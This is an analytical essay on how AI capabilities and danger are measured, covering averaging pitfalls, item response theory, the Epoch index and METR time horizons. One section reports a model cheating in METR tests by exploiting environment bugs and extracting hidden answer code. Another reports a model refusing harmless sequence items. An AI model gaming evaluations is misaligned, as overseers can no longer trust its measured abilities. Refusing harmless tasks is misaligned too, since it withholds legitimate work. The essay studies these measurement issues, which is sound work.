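Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly during training. The timing varied between runs, though the abilities appeared earlier on average in larger models. Each ability appeared as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that version gained most of the ability. Their largest model had only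 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to complex skills in frontier models.

The scoring explanation is less reassuring about sudden danger than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack succeeds only if every step works, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of the threat, and the threat can grow quickly even if every step improves smoothly. Measuring each step gives evaluators advance notice. If they see an 80% success rate per step, they can work out that a moderate improvement would make the whole attack succeed more often than not.

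An average over the steps can fail to give that notice. Suppose nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 90% per step, but the whole attack works only 9% of the time. If the weak step improves to 90%, the average rises to 98%, while the attack's success rate rises to 82%. Evaluators therefore need the rate for each step, and should also ask whether a human attacker could do the weak step. The results on random seeds also suggest that tests of smaller models may show only how likely the next model is to acquire an ability, so developers still have to test the model they train.

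### Averages can reverse a ranking

Researchers often average scores across tests and, as Oh (2026) describes, declare the model with the highest average superior. If two models take a cybersecurity test and a biology test, for example, which one has the higher average can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the models.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 98% | 75% | A |
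| Biology | 40% | 70% | B |
| Mean, equal weights | 69% | 72.5% | B |
| Mean, cybersecurity counted twice | 78.7% | 73.3% | A |
| Mean log-odds, equal weights | 1.74 | 0.97 | A |

B leads on the plain average, but A leads if cybersecurity counts twice, or if the evaluators keep the weights equal and average log-odds instead of percentages. Evaluators can double the weight of cybersecurity without intending to. If the cybersecurity test has 200 tasks and the biology test has 100, pooling all 300 has the same effect as counting cybersecurity twice. So does marking the cybersecurity test out of 200 points and the biology test out of 100, then adding the points.

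As with composite ratings, evaluators who average scores across tests have to defend their weights unless one model scores highest on every test. It may be better not to average danger scores at all, because a model that is weak in biology may still be able to attack software. OpenAI avoids this problem by rating cybersecurity and biology separately, but an average within one field can have the same problem, for instance when it combines attacks on browsers with attacks on operating systems.

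### One attempt or the best of several

A one-attempt success rate is the average chance that a single try works. A best-of-k rate is the chance that at least one of k tries works, averaged over the tasks. If the model succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ and the attempts are independent, its best-of-k rate on that task is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Suppose one model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any task. With one attempt per task, the first model averages 50% and the second 20%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the first model still averages 50% with five attempts, but the second reaches 67%, and 89% with ten. For a given one-attempt average, the success rate over repeated attempts is highest when every task has the same chance of being solved, so the one-attempt average alone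 isn't enough to predict it.

Evaluators can estimate the rate for a smaller k from a larger set of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, they work out how often k attempts picked at random from the n would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. In the earlier example of ten hacking tasks with five attempts each, 26 of the 50 attempts with tools succeeded, so the average one-attempt rate was 52%. The formula gives 64% for best-of-two, against the 80% for best-of-five.

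A best-of-k rate describes a threat only if the attacker can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can usually test an exploit, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may have no easy way to tell which one is good, so a high best-of-ten rate in biology could overstate how much a model helps. Researchers also use best-of-k rates to study whether training taught a model a new ability or only made it show an existing one more often.

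### The theory behind an average

Even a plain average rests on assumptions about capability. *Position* traces it to classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε.

The error must average zero and be unrelated to θ. Averaging over the tasks also treats them as equally informative about the model. Other theories would interpret the same results differently. Some assume that a test-taker will normally fail a task unless it has every skill the task requires, while others assume that any one of the skills is enough. Suppose a model fails a hacking task that involves finding a flaw and writing an exploit. If the task needs both skills, the model may lack only one, but if either would have been enough, say because the task has an easy route through each, the failure suggests that it lacks both.

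*Position* argues that AI systems break the assumption that error is random. Rewording a question, changing a model's settings or adding earlier conversation can systematically shift the model's performance. Test writers usually phrase each question only one way, and often write all the questions in a similar style, so adding more questions doesn't necessarily cancel the shift.

Its experiment with seven small open models shows that scores can depend on the theory used. Averages and a latent-trait model mostly ranked the models alike. But one model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions, and the latent-trait model gave it a higher ability estimate on one set because those questions were harder. Of two skill-based analyses, one attributed wrong answers to poor social reasoning, while the other could attribute some of them to a lack of world knowledge and so gave much higher social-reasoning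 scores.

*Position* considers the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, which only need to be quick, standard and roughly correlated with usefulness. It replies that developers can use them that way, but still make assumptions about which variation is noise. A second objection, which seems stronger, is that a test should predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret its scores. The paper accepts that prediction matters. For dangerous capabilities, however, evaluators rarely see the outcome they want to predict, and hope never to see it, so they have to rely more on an argument about why the tasks represent the danger. Such arguments are often weak even for ordinary tests. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many rested on unclear definitions or weak analytical methods.

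### Ranking claims and capability claims

A test may rank models well even when it is a poor guide to what any of them can do. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML) argues that a ranking needs only reliability, while a claim about capability needs evidence that performance extends beyond the benchmark. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, rankings within groups of models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9. But two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrase.

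Scores fell when the structure of the tasks changed. Paul contrasts 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 with 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. On software-engineering tests, scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, though the rankings stayed the same.

Newer models have scored far above 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Paul's distinction still holds, but the 0.37% figure was a poor predictor of how models would score on the test within months.

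The software-engineering comparison relies on an older test that Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates as flawed. An OpenAI audit had found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had test cases that rejected correct solutions. The drop to 77.8% may therefore reflect memorisation and faulty marking as well as the change in task structure.

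*Measuring the Ruler* (Schmon) argues that evaluators must validate each pairing of a benchmark and a system, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence of general reasoning if the developer optimised the model for similar puzzles. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) finds that comparisons between training methods withstand distortions that affect every model alike. However, contamination can affect some models and not others, so it can also distort rankings.

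Both kinds of claim appear in safety decisions. The claim that a model has reached a threshold is a capability claim, which a stable leaderboard can't establish. A developer who argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market makes a ranking claim, which can hold even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous either model is. To support that claim, the test must still rank the models by the ability that matters for the harm, and the developer must have tried equally hard to get the best performance from both.

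## Capability indexes fitted to many tests

A model that solves 60% of a hard set of tasks may be stronger than one that solves 90% of an easy set, but the percentages alone don't reveal this. Item response theory, the main family of latent-trait models, tries to separate the strength of the test-taker from the difficulty of the test. It gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

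P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, θ − b. The chance of success is therefore 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

A common extension gives each task its own slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

On a task with a large slope, success goes from rare to almost certain over a narrow range of ability.

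### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so both have to come from the same table of results. Suppose three models each make many attempts at three tasks, with these success rates:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | 95% | 88% | 73% |

In log-odds, A's row becomes 0, −1, −2, B's becomes 1, 0, −1, and C's becomes 3, 2, 1. B leads A by 1 on every task, and C leads B by 2. Each task is 1 unit harder than the one before. If we set A's ability at 0, the abilities are 0, 1 and 3, and the difficulties are 0, 1 and 2.

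Real results are noisier, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. The method also works when the table has gaps. If C had never tried task 1, its results on the other two tasks would still place it two units above B, and so three above A. Researchers can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

### What the results leave open

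Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so it changes no prediction. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and C does not have "three times the ability" of B, because their scores of 3 and 1 could just as well be 8 and 6. If the tasks have slopes, we can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slopes without changing any prediction. C's lead over B is still twice B's lead over A after any of these changes, so this is an interval scale.

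That conclusion takes the form of the curve for granted. As Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, recounts, Frederic Lord and others have objected that any order-preserving change to the abilities produces an equally valid model. Lord made the argument in 1975, and the Rasch model illustrates it well. Replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential, u = exp(θ) and v = exp(b), and the formula becomes

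P = u / (u + v).

This version predicts exactly the same success rate for every model on every task. But the three abilities are now 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the gains are 1.7 and 17.4. The second gain is now about ten times the first, instead of twice. More test results can't show which version is right, because both predict the same results.

### The Rasch school's defence

Fisher, a supporter of the Rasch model, ties it in *Meaningfulness, Sufficiency, Invariance and Conjoint Additivity* to several properties he considers essential to measurement. Under the model, the number of tasks solved contains all the information about ability in the results, so it doesn't matter which tasks were solved. Comparisons between test-takers are also the same on any set of tasks, as B's lead over A was in the table. And because ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, the model has the additive structure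 that Luce and Tukey used to get interval scales from orderings.

Critics can accept all of this, because the other properties still hold in the exponential version, where ability and difficulty combine by division. The count of solved tasks is just as informative, and B's ability is 2.7 times A's on every task. The properties therefore show that ability and difficulty act separately, but not that subtraction is the right way to combine them.

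Length has the same problem, since we could number rods so that joining them multiplied their numbers instead of adding them. But people can see what doubling a length means, because they can lay two equal rods end to end. The nearest equivalent for the Rasch model is the odds of success. C's odds on any of the tasks are about 7.4 times B's, and B's are about 2.7 times A's. Hernández-Orallo cites a 2019 thesis by Rebecca Freund for the view that claims about odds are meaningful, and they do hold under both versions, since they concern success rates rather than ability numbers. So we can say that C's lead over B in log-odds is twice B's lead over A, but we would need a further argument to say the same about skill.

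Even the claim about odds fails if tasks have different slopes. If one task has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 3, a model with ability 0 succeeds at 50% of attempts on the first and 18% on the second. A model with ability 2 succeeds at 88% and 99%. The second task is harder for the weak model but easier for the strong one, and no single odds ratio describes the strong model's lead on both tasks. Fisher complains that researchers usually presume they are measuring something without testing for such problems.

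### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a model with slopes for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates AI models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They treat each benchmark as if it were one large task, and its percentage score as a success rate:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

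where C is the capability of model m, and D and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a full table. A computer then found the values that made the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a penalty that discourages extreme values.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses two models as anchors instead. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between scores have no meaning, as with Celsius temperatures, so the fact that 150 is 15% more than 130 does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

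In September 2026, Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* gave Astra a score of 167. The step from GPT-5 to Astra is therefore 85% as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. This comparison is meaningful only if the index is an interval scale.

Epoch's best-known claims about the index also assume that its points are equal steps in capability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gave 14 points a year. Treating 15 points a year as a steady pace of progress assumes that a point stands for as much capability at 130 as at 160. The 90% figure compares two rates, so it doesn't depend on the choice of unit, but it still requires steps above and below the score where the pace changed to be equal.

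If the form of the curve is only a convention, rescaling can remove the acceleration. We can stretch the scale by a factor of 1.9 below the best score as of April 2024 and leave it unchanged above that point. Every model keeps its rank, and if we stretch the benchmarks' curves to match, every predicted benchmark score stays the same. But the best capability score then rises at the same pace before and after April 2024. Epoch's scale is simpler, because the stretched scale requires every benchmark's curve to have a kink at the same level of capability, for no independent reason. Simplicity is weaker support for Epoch's scale than an observation would be.

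The benchmark scores do little to settle this question. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. This is a weak test because the two shapes are similar through the middle. They also found that capability on their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A typical year's gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Steady progress on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, as with the abilities 0, 1 and 3.

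*Frontier Lag* illustrates what carries over between scales. When it replaced the ECI with two other general ratings of AI models, the results it rechecked kept their signs. It converted a cut-off of 12 ECI points by matching percentiles, which depend only on order, and got 94.7 points on one rating and 5 on the other.

### How firm is the acceleration?

Even if we accept the scale, the evidence for an acceleration is weaker than "90% faster" suggests. In the original paper, the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

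Refitting the index 100 times, each time leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, gave a median gain of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose scores AI companies publish than on other benchmarks. That difference equals two or three months' progress and was not statistically significant. These results suggest that neither a few unusual benchmarks nor selective reporting explains the overall trend. They can't show that the index's units are equal, because every refit uses the same kind of curve.

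Ho and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the index. It describes each model with one number, although models specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, much as pooling tasks does in a plain average. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, so a model's apparent lead could come partly from the software around it.

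### Levels tied to what tasks demand

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from the test-takers' results, so adding new models can change all the estimates, and a task that no model has solved has no reliable difficulty estimate. Two lines of work try to set difficulty independently of the models.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics. Each grades one demand of a task, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people think, from 0 to 5 or above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 test questions. For each demand, the researchers then plotted how an AI model's success fell as the level rose, and estimated the model's ability from the curve. This gives each model a profile of 18 abilities that doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

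A profile can explain a failure as well as predict it. In the paper's illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. One rubric also covers volume, so a question that bundles ten easy sums and requires all ten answers to be right isn't rated as needing deeper mathematical reasoning.

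Zhou and colleagues report that these levels predicted success on individual questions better than their comparison methods, especially on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the rubrics capture something real, but not that the levels are evenly spaced. A sufficiently flexible prediction method would do just as well if the levels were renumbered in any way that kept their order.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to give the levels a firmer meaning by tying them to the world's population. If a share p of all people would get a question right, its level is

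L = −log_B(p).

With a base B of 10, a question is at level 0 if everyone can answer it, level 1 if one person in ten can, and level 2 if one in a hundred can. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same factor, so the formula gives a ratio scale for how rare success is among people.

This is less clearly a ratio scale for what a question demands. Level 4 is twice level 2, but success at level 4 is a hundred times rarer, and the human data don't show which comparison reflects the reasoning required. The paper also describes the rubrics as built so that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, which is a different rule from the formula. Under that rule, doubling the demand of a question with a 10% success rate would raise the rate to 25%.

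The population figures are also estimates, which a language model extrapolated from people who took existing tests to the whole world, allowing for age, schooling and other differences. The project reports that its best method had low errors when extrapolating from subgroups to full samples of test-takers. It would need to show similar accuracy against a representative sample of humanity to support the world-population levels, including on questions that very few people can answer. It would also need a reason to prefer the logarithm over other ways of expressing rarity to support ratio claims about ability.

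### A test scored in bits

Hernández-Orallo goes further and claims a true zero, in a test called C-test ONE. Each item shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. Its difficulty is the smallest value found, over possible hints, of

(bits needed to write the hint) + log₂(tokens used to work out the answer).

A small language model, the reference machine, computes both parts. A hint takes fewer bits if the reference machine assigns high probability to its words after the sequence, and it counts only if the machine then continues the sequence correctly. For one sequence, the hint "British peerage and ROYGBIV colors" was enough and took 54 bits. For several others, the machine needed no hint, so their total difficulty was about 10 bits.

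A model's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. In theory, a systematic search through possible hints takes up to about 2ⁿ steps for an item of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the search. A problem at zero bits needs essentially no search, and the bits for separate pieces of information add up, so there is more reason to treat this scale as additive than the ECI.

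Twelve models took the first version of the test, which had 51 usable items for its main reference machine. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' abilities had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. These rank correlations support the order of the items and models, but they can't support ratios of difficulty or ability.

To test the ratio claim, Hernández-Orallo compared abilities under three reference machines. If the three sets of abilities share a true zero, they should differ only by a constant factor, and they very nearly did. Abilities under the weakest machine were about 1.46 times those under the main one, and no line fitted between two machines had an intercept that differed from zero by a statistically significant amount. He presents this only as an empirical check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

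Squaring all the abilities would also leave them proportional, with a factor of about 2.1 instead of 1.46, so the check can support a shared zero but not equal units. Even the shared zero may be partly a result of the fitting procedure, which adds artificial data points with perfect success at zero difficulty. Bit counts for particular items also differ between machines. One sequence took 11 bits under the main machine and 84 under another, while a different sequence took 66 and 8.

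A stronger test would compare the number of bits with something measured independently. Hernández-Orallo suggests the computing used in training and in answering. If equal increases in bits matched equal multiples of computing across many kinds of model, the unit would have a meaning outside the test. He would also need to extend the method beyond sequences before the score could be read as general ability.

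### From ability to danger

None of these scales measures danger. The ECI draws on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and other abilities, so a model that is exceptional at hacking but mediocre elsewhere could get an ordinary score. A profile of abilities is more informative, because it could show that a model has the reasoning ability for a biological task but lacks the knowledge. But it wouldn't show whether an attacker could supply that knowledge.

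Equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in danger. Suppose an attack has a difficulty of 5 on a Rasch scale. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its success rate rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. A rise in ability from 4 to 5 increases the success rate from 27% to 50%, and a rise from 8 to 9 increases it from 95% to 98%.

Evaluators could get closer to measuring danger by fitting an index to dangerous-capability tests alone, since Ho and colleagues note that their method works with any set of benchmarks that overlap enough. Such an index would help when a model gets a perfect score on a test, as Astra did on ExploitBench. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's ability, but evaluators could estimate that ability with harder tests, using models tested on both sets to put the scores on one scale. The index would rank models by skill at those tasks. To use it for a safety threshold,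 evaluators would still have to show that a given score predicts what an attacker could achieve with the model.

They would also have to keep refusals from lowering the estimate. Claude Fable 5.1, run without a fallback model, refused 100 of 213 attempts on the sequence test, even though the test's items contain nothing dangerous. Hernández-Orallo suspects that the model's safety filters flagged some sequences as jailbreaks.

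## Ratio claims about task length and human uplift

Epoch's index can't support a claim that one model is twice as capable as another, but the public usually hears two other kinds of score as multiples. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that evaluators predict a model will complete at a stated success rate. Forecasters often quote how many months the horizon takes to double. The other is uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Anthropic has reported an uplift of about 2.5 times. Ratios of time horizons are well defined because hours have a true zero. Points on a grading rubric usually don't, so an uplift multiple based on them depends on how the rubric was written.

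### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known horizons come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updates this page as it tests new models. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Long tasks depend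 heavily on these substitutes. In the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = logistic(slope × log₂(horizon / length)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. With a slope of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon should succeed on 73% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 27% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. METR also reads off an 80% horizon, the length at which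 the curve crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker with unlimited retries could therefore hope to complete about two thirds of such tasks, but further attempts would help little with the remaining third.

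### What a doubled horizon means

If one model has a two-hour horizon and another has a four-hour horizon, the ratio is 2 whether we count in minutes or days. The ratio can also stay the same if we time different people. METR's testers come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and would take longer than someone who already knows the project. If that person needed a fifth of the testers' time on every task, every horizon would shrink to a fifth and the ratios would stay the same.

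The ratios do change if familiarity helps more on long tasks. Suppose an insider needs half the newcomer's time on a one-hour task but only a fifth on a ten-hour task. Two models with horizons of one hour and ten hours in newcomers' time would have horizons of 30 minutes and two hours in insiders' time. Switching to insiders' time would therefore reduce the second model's lead from tenfold to fourfold.

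To say that a model with twice the horizon is "twice as capable", we would have to show that a four-hour task demands twice as much ability as a two-hour task. The test results can't show this, because they fit equally well whether we describe an improvement as a doubling of the horizon or as a fixed increase in its logarithm, as with the Rasch model and its exponential version. Human hours give the doubling a concrete meaning, but they are a property of the tasks rather than the model.

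There is evidence that equal multiples of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose in nearly a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models improved at a steady pace, their horizons would seem to grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then more slowly.

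### The ranking depends on the success rate

Suppose model X has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, while model Y has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.5. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. X's 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, at 4 / 2^1.39, or about 1.5 hours. Y's slope is half as steep, so its 80% horizon is 2.77 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, at 5 / 2^2.77, or about 0.7 hours.

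| Success rate | Model X's horizon | Model Y's horizon | Y's horizon as a multiple of X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5 hours | 34 hours | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 5 hours | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.48 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.05 |

The two curves cross at 3.2 hours, where both models succeed 58% of the time. X is better on shorter tasks and Y on longer ones. Someone who gets a single chance at a target would prefer X for a one-hour job, while someone who can keep retrying a 20-hour job would prefer Y. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort them.

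If two models have the same slope, the ratio of their horizons is the same at every success rate. The models' true slopes may be more similar than the separately fitted curves suggest. In March, METR (2026) compared several ways of fitting the data, and a single slope for all models gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit. Some apparent reversals between models could therefore be due to noise in the estimated slopes.

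A similar effect seems to appear in figures on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight hours. If we treat these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through each month's pair of points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a factor of 2.6. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a factor of 1.3.

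The exact values deserve little trust, because a curve drawn through two points is crude and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The reason the 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon is more robust. In log-odds, success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. As a result, "the horizon more than doubled" is true at a 50% success rate but false at 80%.

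### Errors in the estimates

Until March 2026, METR's fitting software penalised steep slopes by mistake, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less, so the ratios between them changed. Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

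In one of METR's checks on that figure, altering the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The better record produced a shorter horizon because the curve no longer had to be shallow to account for occasional failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled to over two hours. Failures on tasks of a few minutes can affect an estimate of about half a day this much because the suite had few long tasks, and none longer than 30 hours, to constrain that end of the curve.

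The choice of tasks also matters. Excluding the publicly available tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cut the Opus 4.6 figure by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well, apparently without having memorised them. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

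METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a claim that a new model has twice its predecessor's horizon can be weak. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the two separate intervals suggest, because both models face the same tasks and share some of the error. Trends over longer periods are more reliable. Writing for METR (2026) in January, a main contributor to its original paper estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, but still complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

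### Scoring a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

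| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, for the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was easier. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

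The ranking also depends on how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that when cheating counts as failure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research tasks.

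The appropriate rule depends partly on the danger in question. Someone who wants to know whether the model could do a programmer's job has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure. For cybersecurity, breaking into the test environment may be evidence of the skill evaluators are looking for, but they learn little from it about how long a task the model could otherwise complete.

### Which doublings survive

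The UK's AISI estimates horizons only for cybersecurity, using a narrow set of tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time for the 80% horizon since late 2024 to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This raises the estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend, which is sensible with only two models.

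"The 80% horizon on these tasks doubled in under five months" is a meaningful claim that other evaluators could test by repeating the measurements. It would still hold if task lengths were measured with a faster group of human experts, provided they were faster by the same factor on every task. The stronger claim that horizons doubled at every success rate requires the slopes to stay constant. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% success, which is some evidence that the slopes stayed constant on its tasks, at least up to November 2025.

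A claim that progress has accelerated also assumes that each doubling is an equally large step. METR's series since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days, while its models since 2023 give about 131 days. The horizons therefore grew faster in the later period, but it is less clear whether the models' underlying ability did too, since Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could make steady improvement look like a burst. None of these figures shows that hacking ability, or the danger from it, doubled.

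The best models have since become too capable for METR's earlier suite to measure well. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and a ratio between two horizons is only as accurate as the estimates of human time used to calculate them.

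### Benchmark hours and working hours

Tasks that a computer can mark differ from much of the work people do. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Within its own research, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

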